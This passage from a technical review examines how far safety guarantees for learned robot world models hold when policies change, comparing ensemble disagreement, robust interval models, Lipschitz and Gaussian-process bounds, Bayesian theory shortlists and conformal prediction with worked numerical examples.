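On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame. Friction was also the same in every training run, so none of the three predictors could learn how the block moves at other friction levels, and they made much the same mistake on the slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble probably wouldn't help, although they did not test one. Training with several levels of friction probably would help, but only with changes in friction, and the next change could involve anything else that stayed constant during training.

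A shared encoder can cause the same problem at an earlier stage. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what the encoder preserves. If wet and dry tiles produce the same latent state, every ensemble member receives the same input for both. Their predictions may still differ, but the difference cannot depend on whether the floor is wet.

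*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports similar gaps in a retest of UNISafe on a robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. UNISafe prevented many failures when the robot jerked the tomato out of the pan, because the ensemble had never seen such an action. It did much worse when the camera images arrived ten frames (about two thirds of a second) late. Each old image looked normal, so the ensemble's disagreement stayed low even though its predictions were wrong. The ensemble also missed a slippery patch in a car simulation. In a simulated robot-arm task, UNISafe had the fewest failures when conditions changed, but it flagged so many states that the robot often stalled.

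Comparing each prediction with what the robot observes next is more reliable. This observed error doubled on the slippery floor in Push-T. Cao and Bansal's filter uses this error, and when images arrived late, it prevented at least twice as many failures as any other filter they tested. But the error can be measured only after the robot has acted, and a verifier must return its result before then.

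### Where disagreement is useful

The case for ensembles is strongest for models of low-dimensional physical states. Berger and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which one-step disagreement among such models helped predict the error of a whole imagined run.

In latent models, disagreement indicates error best for a single step under familiar conditions. In Push-T, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56 one step ahead, and a prediction from the worst quarter had higher disagreement than one from the rest 80% of the time. By 15 imagined steps, the correlation had fallen to 0.22. The signal could therefore be useful to a monitor on a running robot, but probably not to a verifier that has to cover hundreds of imagined steps.

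Estimates of this kind don't always require an ensemble. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) derives three from a single video model trained on 200 simulated tasks. The first decodes the predicted latent state into an image, re-encodes it and measures how much the latent state has changed. The second measures how much a prediction still changes during the last steps of generating it, and the third measures how much it varies with the random seed. On about 9,000 new sequences from the training tasks, each signal's rank correlation with the quality of the imagined run had an absolute value of about 0.80. However, these sequences resembled the training data, so they don't test how well the signals work after the policy changes.

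The signals also help decide what data to collect. For each of ten tasks that the model had never seen, Hansen and Wang recorded 50 runs, choosing actions for which the first signal indicated that the model's predictions were unreliable. After further training on these runs, planning with the model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.276. Training on runs by expert policies instead gave 0.362, and training on runs with random actions gave 0.228. In a simulator, a misleading estimate only wastes a run, but on a real robot the same method would send the robot into situations that the model cannot predict.

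Disagreement can also screen policies that have already passed verification. In the earlier example, 10 safe and about 20 unsafe policies passed out of 1,000 candidates. If a disagreement check then rejects one of the safe policies and 16 of the unsafe ones, nine safe and about four unsafe policies remain, and the unsafe share falls from about two thirds to under a third. This improvement assumes that the developers did not also optimise the policies to pass the check. If they did, training would favour policies for which the members agree, including those for which they are all wrong in the same way.

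High disagreement between the models is therefore a good reason to stop the robot or collect more data. Low disagreement is a poor reason to trust a proof, because the bound on the real failure probability holds only if u is never too small, and comparing models fitted to the same data cannot establish that. Establishing it requires other information, such as a known limit on how much the environment's behaviour can differ between neighbouring states.

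## What must be assumed to bound errors where data are missing?

Instead of relying on one fitted model, a verifier can keep every model that is compatible with the record and require the policy to be safe in the worst of them. Missing data then make a proof harder to obtain, whereas in a single fitted model they can hide a danger, as happened on the ledge. The worst-case calculation covers all the compatible models, while an ensemble's disagreement reflects only a few of them. But the record contains almost no information about actions the policy never took, so developers have to narrow the set of models with assumptions.

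### The worst model that fits the record

An *interval Markov decision process* gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. It is the simplest kind of *robust Markov decision process*, a model with a set of possible transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a robust model as a game in which the agent picks actions and an opponent, called nature, picks the probabilities in the set that are worst for the agent.

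In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) calculate the limits from counts. They treat each recorded move from a given state under a given action as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. For 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson method sets the upper limit at the bias that would give a count this low or lower only 5% of the time. In the ledge example, one visit in 1,000 crossings limits the probability of reaching the ledge to 0.0047. As before, one visit without a fall limits the probability of falling from it only to 0.95. Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

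To find the worst case for a policy, the verifier solves

F(s) = max over allowed p of Σ p(s′) · F(s′),

where F(s) is the highest possible failure probability from state s, and F is 1 for a fall and 0 for the far side. With intervals the maximum is easy to find. The verifier gives every next state its lower limit and then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state. Suppose a step leads to a fall with probability 0 to 0.1, to a stumble with 0.1 to 0.4 and to safety with 0.5 to 0.9, and one stumble in five ends in a fall. The lower limits use up 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, the fall gets 0.1 and the stumble 0.3, so the worst case is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18. The verifier repeats this calculation for all states until the values settle.

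| Policy | Real failure probability | Fitted model | Worst allowed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0045 |
| Short cut over the ledge | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |

If the specification allows a failure probability of 0.01, the original policy passes and the shortcut does not. Both verdicts are right, and they use the same 1,000 crossings as the fitted model, which certified both policies. The method also removes the winner's curse, because its confidence level applies to the environment's probabilities. The bounds therefore hold for all policies at once, and developers can search a million candidates without a correction.

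The intervals assume that someone has listed "fall" as a possible next state, even though the record contains no falls. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) justifies the coin-toss treatment by the Markov property, that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A floor that is wet in patches violates this property unless the state includes the wetness.

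### The price of treating every state separately

The bound of 0.0045 for the original policy is still weaker than the counting bound of 0.003, and the difference can be much larger on longer runs. Suppose a robot passes through 100 different states in turn and completes 1,000 runs without a fall. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, each state's limit may be wrong with a probability of only 0.0005, which makes the limit about 0.0076. Nature can use the worst value in all 100 states, so the bound for a whole run is

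1 − (1 − 0.0076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53.

Counting still gives 0.003. The cruder interval used in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) would raise the limit on visits to the ledge from 0.0047 to 0.044. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows an error of √(log(2/γ)/(2N)) for N trials and a risk γ, or 0.043 for 1,000 trials and a 5% risk.

If the developers know that the fall probability is the same in all 100 states, they can pool the 100,000 steps. This bounds the probability of a fall at 0.00003 per step and 0.003 per run, which is as tight as the bound from counting. Schnitzer and colleagues call this *parameter tying*. More complicated links between probabilities are harder to use. If one unknown probability must be exactly twice another, as in an example by Suilen and colleagues, a verifier can no longer pick the worst value of each separately. Finding the policy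 with the best worst case is then NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers therefore often use a larger set of possible probabilities that ignores the links, which is still sound but gives looser bounds.

### Actions the policy has never tried

If the robot has never steered right on the ledge, the probability of each next state after that action gets the interval from 0 to 1. In the worst model, steering right always causes a fall. More runs or better statistics can't narrow this interval while the policy always steers left, so bounding the probability of a fall below 1 requires an assumption about the environment.

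One such assumption is a known formula with unknown parameters. The original runs of the cart, x′ = ax + bu, fix a at 0.5 + 0.5b but leave b open. Under a new policy u = −kx, the cart's distance from the centre therefore changes at each step by the factor

0.5 + b(0.5 − k).

Without a limit on b, this factor can take any value unless k = 0.5, as in the original policy. Suppose measurements on a test bench show that b is between 0.9 and 1.1. The factor for u = −x is then between −0.05 and 0.05, so there is a valid proof for this policy even though it supplied none of the runs. For u = −2.2x, the factor is between −1.37 and −1.03, so the cart's swings keep growing in every allowed model.

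Schnitzer and colleagues apply the same idea to a simulated Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives depends on the unknown reliability of each channel and on known weights set by the rover's position. If the weights at a third position are the average of those at two others, the chance that a command arrives there is also the average of the chances at the other two. Intervals of 0.90 to 0.94 and 0.70 to 0.78 at those two positions would imply an interval of 0.80 to 0.86 at the third, even if the rover had never been there.

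On 100,000 simulated runs with random actions, separate intervals placed one policy's probability of completing its mission between 0 and 0.797. Accounting for the shared channels narrowed that range to 0.488 to 0.515 on the same runs. Both results hold with 99.9% confidence, but the second also requires the assumed structure to be right.

The data can sometimes refute that structure. If no parameter values fit all the intervals, either the structure is wrong or an event with a probability of at most 0.1% has occurred. Finding values that fit is much weaker evidence that the structure is right. For example, if the cart's motor loses force on strong pushes, a record of only gentle pushes will still fit the linear formula.

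### A limit on how fast the dynamics vary

A weaker assumption than a full formula is that similar situations have similar outcomes. If f(x, u) is the next state, a *Lipschitz constant* L is a number for which

|f(x, u) − f(x₀, u₀)| ≤ L · distance between (x, u) and (x₀, u₀)

for every pair of points. One recorded outcome then limits the outcomes nearby. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) applies the limit to the learned model's error instead, so that the error at a new point is at most the error at a recorded point plus L times the distance.

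The real cart has L = √2, or about 1.41. Suppose it is one metre from the centre and the stronger policy applies a push of −2.2. The nearest point that the original policy's data could contain is 1.68 metres from the centre with a push of −0.84, which moved the cart to 0.84. The two points are 1.52 apart, so the cart's new position must be within 1.41 × 1.52 ≈ 2.15 of 0.84, or between −1.31 and 2.99. The real position, −1.2, lies inside this range, so the bound is correct, but it is too wide to be of much use.

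Now suppose the developers estimate L from the original policy's runs. They get 0.447, because the outcome changes by 0.447 times the distance between any two recorded points. The range shrinks to between 0.16 and 1.52, and the developers wrongly conclude that they have proved the cart stays on its side of the centre, when in fact it crosses. More runs of the same policy would only strengthen the support for 0.447.

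The Lipschitz constant L describes the steepest change anywhere. Keslin (2026) notes in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that without samples from every point, one can estimate only a lower bound on L, but developers need an upper bound. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes the constant is known and calls this reasonable because many methods can estimate it from data. That defence is weak when the data come from one policy. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) points out that earlier estimators gave no certificate of their quality, and states conditions under which its own estimate holds with high probability.

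More varied data would help, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that anyone gathering it on a real system must know beforehand that the trials are safe. Knowledge from outside the runs is a better source. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest drawing it from physics or a detailed simulation.

Even a correct constant L can give a useless bound near a ledge. If a robot's height drops by one metre when its wheels move two centimetres, L is at least 50. The bound then allows an error of five metres at a point ten centimetres from the nearest recorded one.

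### A Gaussian process with a bounded norm

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Its *kernel* specifies how strongly the values at two points depend on each other. The method uses recorded values to compute a prediction s(x) and a standard deviation P(x), which is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

The standard deviation alone doesn't guarantee anything about one particular real function. For that, developers also need a limit on the function's *norm*, a number that grows with its size and roughness as measured by the kernel. For measurements without noise, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the bound

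|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²),

where ‖f‖ is the norm of the real function and ‖s‖ that of the prediction.

Suppose there is one recorded value of 0.5, and a new point has a kernel value of 0.8 with the recorded point, on a scale where 1 means the same point. The prediction at the new point is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, and the predicted function has a norm of 0.5. If the real function's norm is at most 1.3, the error is at most 0.6 × √(1.69 − 0.25) = 0.72. If the developers use the predicted function's norm as their estimate of the real function's norm, the square root is zero, so the error bound is zero everywhere.

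That estimate is the natural one to compute from data, but it never exceeds the true value and may fall below it. Wenzel and colleagues note that finite data generally give only an underestimate of the norm, and that the heuristics people use instead void the safety guarantees. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a survey, calls the problem "largely unsolved".

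SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system without unsafe trials, tries only settings where the prediction minus β standard deviations is above a safety threshold. The correct β depends on the norm, but developers typically just set it to 2, 3 or 4. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* measured the consequences by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function with three ways of choosing β.

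| Choice of β | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated from a norm that is too small | 1,338 |
| Calculated from the true norm | 0 |

The two calculated versions were supposed to fail in at most 1% of runs. Guessing a very large norm doesn't solve the problem either, because the algorithm can get stuck when it can no longer certify any new trial. Fiedler and colleagues add that engineers have little basis for judging what counts as very large. They therefore propose to base safety on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement noise, whose meaning an engineer can at least check against the physics, and to use the Gaussian process only to choose promising trials.

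Some researchers still try to estimate the norm. Wenzel and colleagues compute the prediction's norm on increasingly dense sets of points and extrapolate its growth. This method requires noise-free samples spread evenly over the whole region, and safe access to all of it, which a policy's own runs do not provide. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) compares a neural network's estimate with the norms of randomly generated functions to get an overestimate with a stated confidence. That confidence presumably depends on how closely the real function resembles the random ones. Conformal bounds don't require this norm, but they assume that future errors resemble past ones.

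### A prior that includes the truth

The third approach assigns probabilities to the models themselves. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a finite or countable list of theories about the environment. Each theory has a *prior* weight, set before any data arrive, and a *posterior* weight, proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under that theory.

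They sort the theories by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a share α of the running total up to and including it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the shortlist at all times, and

real probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory on the shortlist.

The data need not be independent, so the policy may change while they accumulate. A simpler bound holds for independent data, but only after some number of observations that the theorem doesn't specify.

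Suppose the developers consider three possible probabilities of a fall from the ledge and give them equal prior weight. They have seen one visit, which ended in recovery.

| Fall probability under the theory | Prior | Posterior | Share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.063 | 0.06 |

For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.333 ≈ 0.017. All three theories then remain candidates, and the bound is 0.9. The posterior-weighted average is 0.21, less than half the true value of 0.5, which is why Bengio and colleagues look for the most cautious plausible theory instead of averaging.

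Further visits would soon rule out wrong theories, but only those that are wrong about actions the robot takes. Suppose that steering right on the ledge is fatal under one theory and harmless under another, with prior weights of 1% and 99%. If the robot always steers left, both theories predict the record equally well, so their weights remain at 1% and 99% after a million crossings. A shortlist with α = 0.05 would leave out the theory that steering right is fatal. A 95% guarantee of keeping that theory on the list if it is true requires α below 0.0005, and the developers can know this only if they know how little prior weight they gave to the true theory.

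The guarantee fails if the true theory isn't on the original list. With independent data, the posterior then settles on the listed theories that are closest to the truth on the distribution that supplied the data. If the data come from a policy's own runs, the posterior can settle on a theory that is accurate about left turns but completely wrong about right turns.

### Discarding models that fail

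Developers can also start with several complete models, each with its own safety proof, and remove the wrong ones during operation. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) combine differential equations for the environment with a control program and a computer-checked proof that the program keeps the system safe. A *verification-preserving model update* changes the equations and adapts the program and the proof. One update adds a disturbance to the equations and makes the controller more cautious to compensate. Another models a stationary obstacle as a moving one.

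The system then runs as follows.

1. Allow only actions that are safe in every remaining model.
2. Take one of them and observe the result.
3. Remove every model that the result contradicts.

In the cart example, call a policy safe if the cart never ends a step further from the centre than it began. The developers keep three models that fit the original runs, with b = 0.2, b = 1 and b = 2. Policies u = −kx with k between 0.25 and 1.25 are safe in all three. For k = 1, the models predict that one step multiplies the cart's position by 0.4, 0 and −0.5 respectively, so one such push identifies the right model if disturbances are small. Here it leaves only b = 1, and the permitted range of k widens to between 0 and 2. The optimistic method described earlier would have switched the motor off at once, which is unsafe if b = 2.

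Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that favours actions that are safe in all the models but for which the models predict different outcomes. In a simulated cruise-control task with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, their method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes, and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method.

The safety theorem requires one of the initial models to be accurate. If the cart's developers had kept only b = 0.2 and b = 0.4, they would have considered k = 4 safe. The real cart would have ended the step on the other side of the centre, three times as far away as it started. That result would have contradicted both models, but only after the unsafe step.

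### When a sound bound permits nothing

A larger set of models is more likely to include the real environment, but fewer policies are safe in every model in the set. For the cart, the developers can choose the largest value of b they consider possible and keep every model with b from zero up to that value.

| Largest b considered | Policies u = −kx that are safe in every model |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | k from −0.5 to 3.5 |
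| 1 | k from 0 to 2 |
| 2 | k from 0.25 to 1.25 |
| 10 | k from 0.45 to 0.65 |
| No limit | k = 0.5 only |

The first row is unsound, because the real cart has b = 1 and is safe only for k between 0 and 2. The last row is sound without any assumption about the motor's strength, but it certifies only the policy that generated the data. The rows in between depend on the limit the developers set on b, and they cannot determine that limit from the original runs.

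Bengio and colleagues found the same trade-off in a test with ten possible actions, some of which could trigger an explosion. Their filter rarely rejected an action when α was close to 1, and the agent often died. Lowering α toward 0 made the filter reject almost everything, so there were few deaths but also little reward. The prior was spread evenly over 1,024 possibilities, so a 95% guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005, which is well within the overcautious range. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem because, even with unlimited data, some simple theory may fit the data and still classify a harmless action as harmful.

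Marzari and colleagues report that bounds on the states a policy can reach get looser as the horizon grows. Splitting the starting region into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

A robot on a factory floor can usually stop when no action passes the check, losing only time, but a drone in flight or a car on a motorway may have no action that is safe in every model. Fulton and Platzer's theorem assumes that at least one such action always exists, and each model that developers add as a precaution can rule out the only one left.

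## Can the guarantee be renewed after each policy update?

Developers who can keep running the robot can collect new runs after every policy update, measure the model's errors and calculate a new safety margin instead of assuming a limit on the errors. *Conformal prediction* turns past prediction errors into a margin with a stated coverage rate, without a formula for the environment or a Lipschitz constant. It does require future runs to resemble the recorded ones, and a policy update can make them differ.

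### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a car has to pass a pedestrian, and a model predicts the pedestrian's path. For each of 19 recorded runs, the developers compute a *score*, here the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. If the next run comes from the same process as these, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the largest score, so the new run has it with probability 1/20. The largest recorded score is therefore a margin that holds for the next run with 95% probability.

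With n recorded runs and an allowed miss rate α, the margin is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 1,000 runs and α = 0.1, that is the 901st. If the car stays at least the required distance plus this margin from the predicted path, it keeps the required distance from the real pedestrian in at least 90% of runs. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model can be a black box. A poor model has large errors, which widen the margin, but the margin is still valid.

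The argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that all orders of the n + 1 runs are equally likely. Independent runs under unchanged conditions are exchangeable, but the steps within one run usually aren't, because each depends on the one before. Robots that work together also affect each other's errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) therefore combines the errors of all robots of the same type into one score per mission, so 30 missions with five such robots count as 30 data points, not 150.

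A 90% coverage rate also doesn't guarantee that the margin holds in rare situations. The robot in the ledge example reaches the ledge in 0.1% of its crossings, so a margin can hold for 90% of crossings and be wrong every time the robot is on the ledge.

### How many runs each margin takes

The 90% is an average over all the sets of runs that the developers might have recorded, and an unlucky set gives a margin that is too small. They can ask for more, namely 95% confidence that the margin from their particular set covers at least 90% of future runs. One way to get this is to replace α with a smaller working error rate,

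α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the permitted risk of an unlucky set. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the correction has the following effect.

| Runs | Working error rate | Score used as the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.0001 | largest |
| 200 | 0.013 | 198th smallest |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 939th smallest |
| 10,000 | 0.088 | 9,123rd smallest |

With fewer than 150 runs, the working error rate is negative, so this method gives no margin. The limit comes from a loose approximation. Cherenson and Panagou instead calculate the rank from the exact binomial distribution, which requires only (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or 29 runs.

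That condition is the earlier formula for counting runs without a failure, so conformal prediction needs at least as many runs as counting to establish a low miss rate. For a miss rate of 0.001, it needs about 3,000 runs, or 30 days at 100 crossings a day. Developers have to collect that many runs after every update to renew the guarantee.

### The margin changes the data

Suppose the car has been keeping two metres clear of the predicted path, and the recorded errors suggest that one metre would be enough. The developers reduce the margin, and the car drives closer to the pedestrian. The pedestrian reacts by stepping further aside than before, so one metre is no longer enough. The developers set the margin using data that depend on the policy, but changing the margin also changes the policy.

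Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how far coverage can fall when nobody renews the margin. They used a fixed world model and 192 recorded one-step movements of a single real robot arm. To imitate a change of policy, they drew mostly small movements for calibration and mostly large ones for testing. Margins meant to cover 90% of cases covered only 55.0%.

Weighting each old score by how often its situation occurs under the new policy, divided by how often it occurred under the old one, restored coverage to about 91%. This needs no new outcomes, but in the strongest test 500 weighted calibration points were only as informative as about 73 unweighted ones. It also works only for situations that the old policy sometimes met. If the robot has never steered right on the ledge, there is no score to reweight. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that such ratios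 are hard to evaluate when the data have many dimensions, which would include camera images.

### Recalibrating in rounds

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) avoids these ratios by enlarging the margin before each update.

1. Choose a first margin so large that the first policy is safe in at least a share 1 − α of runs, and plan the best policy that respects it.
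2. Run that policy n times in the real environment and compute the corrected margin q from the scores.
3. Calculate an upper limit M on how much the planned update could increase the score of any run.
4. Set the new margin to q + M, plan the next policy with it, and go back to step 2.

Developers can find M by comparing how the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, would move in response to the car under each policy. If the largest change in any of the car's controls is d, the pedestrian's position changes by at most βd at any moment, where β is a *sensitivity constant*. The score is a distance, so it also rises by at most βd. A margin of q + βd therefore covers the new policy at least as often as q covered the old one, and the developers know this before they deploy it.

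There is a second circle inside step 3, because M depends on the next policy, which depends on the new margin. The developers can search for a margin that is consistent with the policy it produces. Or they can use a single number κ, an upper limit on how much the score can change for each metre by which the margin changes. If r is the old margin, the new margin r′ has to satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

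If q is no larger than r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a simulation of a drone flying among five others, the first margin r was 8 metres, the measured errors gave q = 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres. By round five, the margin had fallen to about one metre, and the drone made better progress to its goal.

If the measured errors are larger than the old margin, the new margin has to grow to (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be below 1. When κ is 1 or more, every increase in the margin may raise the errors by at least as much, so no margin satisfies the condition. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below 1/3. The drone's margins converged with a κ of 0.6, which the proof doesn't cover.

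They also simulated a car and a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per round. The model predicted that the pedestrian would walk straight on, but the pedestrian moved away from the car. The margin shrank to about 0.78 and held in at least the intended 90% of runs throughout. When they recalibrated in every round but left out M, coverage dropped almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the policy had stopped changing. When they calibrated only once, at the start, coverage collapsed and stayed low.

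The drone simulation is weaker evidence. Every method, including those without M, kept all runs free of collisions because the other drones had themselves learned to avoid collisions.

Each update also carries a risk of an unlucky set of runs. Developers who plan 20 updates can divide the permitted 5% risk equally among them, as with the 100 candidate policies. This sets δ to 0.0025 for each update and raises the minimum number of runs per update from 150 to 300 with the loose correction, or from 29 to 57 with the exact one.

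### A larger margin can be less safe

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to learned models of the robot's own motion. It uses a *control barrier function* h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller allows only actions for which h falls no faster than γh, where γ is a positive constant, so the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the edge. To allow for model error, the controller tightens this limit by an amount proportional to a margin r. Each run's score is the model's largest error in predicting how fast the state changes.

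One of their examples shows that recalibrating without allowing for the policy update can make a safe system unsafe. The system is safe while its state x is at least 0. The model predicts that an action u changes x at the rate u, but the real rate is −(1 + x)u, so every action moves x in the opposite direction from the prediction. Under the original policy, x starts between 0 and 1 and the action is always u = −0.3 for two seconds. In reality x rises, so every run is safe, and the model's error stays below 1.34 in 90% of runs.

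The developers now use 1.34 as the margin, with γ = 0.5. To stay away from the edge, the new controller applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x, which raises x in the model. In reality, x falls below 0 and the model's error exceeds 1.34 in every run. A larger margin would only make the controller push harder in the wrong direction.

In this example, raising the margin by 1 raises the error by at least 2, so κ is at least 2 and no margin is valid. Developers who instead assumed κ = 0.3 and started without a margin would set the next one to 1.34/0.7 ≈ 1.9 and deploy a controller that leaves the safe region in every run.

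The experimental results are less dramatic. In a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used 200 runs per round for calibration and 500 for testing. These are the results after 20 rounds.

| Method | Margin | Share of runs within the margin | Share of runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.25 | 66.8% | 100% |
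| Recalibrated, without allowance for the update | 2.34 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, with allowance | 2.38 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the full method reached the intended 90% coverage, but in this maze the other two calibrated methods were just as safe. A model error larger than the margin removes the guarantee but does not necessarily cause a collision, because the error may occur far from any obstacle or push the robot away from one.

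### The first margin and the sensitivity constant

The scheme assumes a starting margin that is known to be safe. The 2025 paper calls this assumption natural, because developers can usually pick a margin large enough for any policy the car is allowed to use. In the car simulation, the pedestrian's reaction to the car never exceeds a speed of 1 and a run lasts five seconds, so apart from noise, the pedestrian is never more than 5 units from the predicted path. But this calculation uses the pedestrian's top reaction speed, which the runs of one careful policy don't reveal. A margin of 5 may also leave the car no route.

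*Conformal Policy Control* also assumes a safe initial policy. The barrier-function version does not need one, but its guarantee starts only with the second policy, so the first set of runs may include crashes.

The sensitivity constant is harder to obtain. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from Lipschitz constants of the car's and the pedestrian's motion, and the bound can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For the car simulation, their formula gives a β of about 190 if the car and the pedestrian always stay at least 0.8 units apart. With that β, a change of only 0.01 in the car's controls, which range from −5 to 5, would add 1.9 to the margin, more than twice the final margin of 0.78.

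They suggest estimating the constant from data instead, by running the policies for several different margins and taking the steepest response. With enough closely spaced tests, this gives an upper bound at a stated confidence level, and the risk that the bound is wrong adds to δ. But developers then have to run policies with small margins in the real environment before certifying them, which is a form of the probing discussed earlier. An estimate from the old policy's runs alone could be far too low, as the estimate of the cart's Lipschitz constant was.

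Small updates reduce the problem because M shrinks as the update gets smaller. *Deep SPI* also limits how far each update may move the policy. But smaller updates require more rounds, each with its own set of runs.

### Adjusting the margin during a run

Some methods update the margin at every step instead of after every round. *Adaptive conformal inference* compares each prediction with what the robot observes next. It starts with a working error rate α₁ equal to the target α and then applies the rule

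αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ is a step size. The next margin is the (1 − αₜ₊₁) quantile of the errors so far. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.045, which widens the margin, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.005. Nine good steps therefore cancel one miss.

This rule comes with a guarantee that needs no exchangeability. Whatever the sequence of errors, the share of misses in the first T steps differs from α by at most

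(max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ).

For these settings the bound is 0.95/(0.05T), or 19/T. After 100 steps it allows an extra miss rate of 0.19, so up to 29% of the predictions may have missed. After 1,000 steps the extra rate is 0.019, so up to 11.9% may have missed.

The guarantee covers only the average miss rate, but a single miss at the wrong moment can make a robot fall. All 119 misses could happen on the ledge. A useless rule that used an infinite margin for nine steps and a margin of zero for the tenth would also miss about 10% of the time. The adaptive rule makes the margin infinite whenever the working error rate falls to zero or below, which takes three misses in a row from the starting value. A robot can respond to an infinite margin only by stopping or switching to a fallback, and by then it has made three bad predictions.

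Low average error doesn't imply low average harm either, because the robot's actions influence what happens next. For their guarantee, Huang and colleagues assume that the policy is *eventually safe*, meaning that errors become rare if the margin stays large for long enough. A walking robot might achieve this by slowing down. They tested a policy that switches to cautious driving when the predicted gap to other cars, adjusted for uncertainty, gets too small. In a highway simulation with speeds of up to 50 metres per second, above the training maximum of 30, it drove for an average of 34.9 seconds before a crash or the 40-second limit, compared with 13.3 seconds for the fast policy alone. Some runs with the switching policy still ended in crashes.

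### The slippery car and the robot arm

Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference in a safety filter for latent world models. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one it infers from the new camera image. It uses recent distances to set a radius around the next predicted state, then searches within that radius for the least safe state. If that state is too dangerous, the fallback policy takes over.

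Their first test is a simulated car that steers around obstacles. They trained its world model on 1,500 runs, none of which contained a slippery patch, and then added a patch where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. There the car travelled further at each step than the model predicted, so the observed error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

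The car crashed with UNISafe, the filter based on ensemble disagreement. Disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the collision and was no higher inside the patch than outside it. A third filter, ACoFi, also uses conformal inference, but it checks whether its safety estimates are consistent with each other. The car crashed with this filter too, because estimates learned from the same wrong model can be perfectly consistent.

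In the second test, a simulated arm must place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model had learned from 3,000 runs, 1,286 of them failures. Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures when conditions were unchanged. Even then, the model's ordinary errors mattered: in one example, they caused a filter with no adaptation to intervene only once the vase was tipping over. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed the images, their filter completed the most runs, while UNISafe was safer but often stalled. The same kind of ensemble that was overconfident about the car was overcautious about the arm. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm's contacts and larger range of actions make disagreement within the ensemble more likely.

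They state that their filter reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee. They prove a loose limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, which counts as a miss. They cap the radius to keep meaningless states out of the search, and the cap raises the limit further. With the settings for the simulated arm, the long-run miss rate is at most 30%, with a probability of at least 95%. For the real arm that threw a tomato into a bin, it is at most 45%, with a probability of at least 75%.

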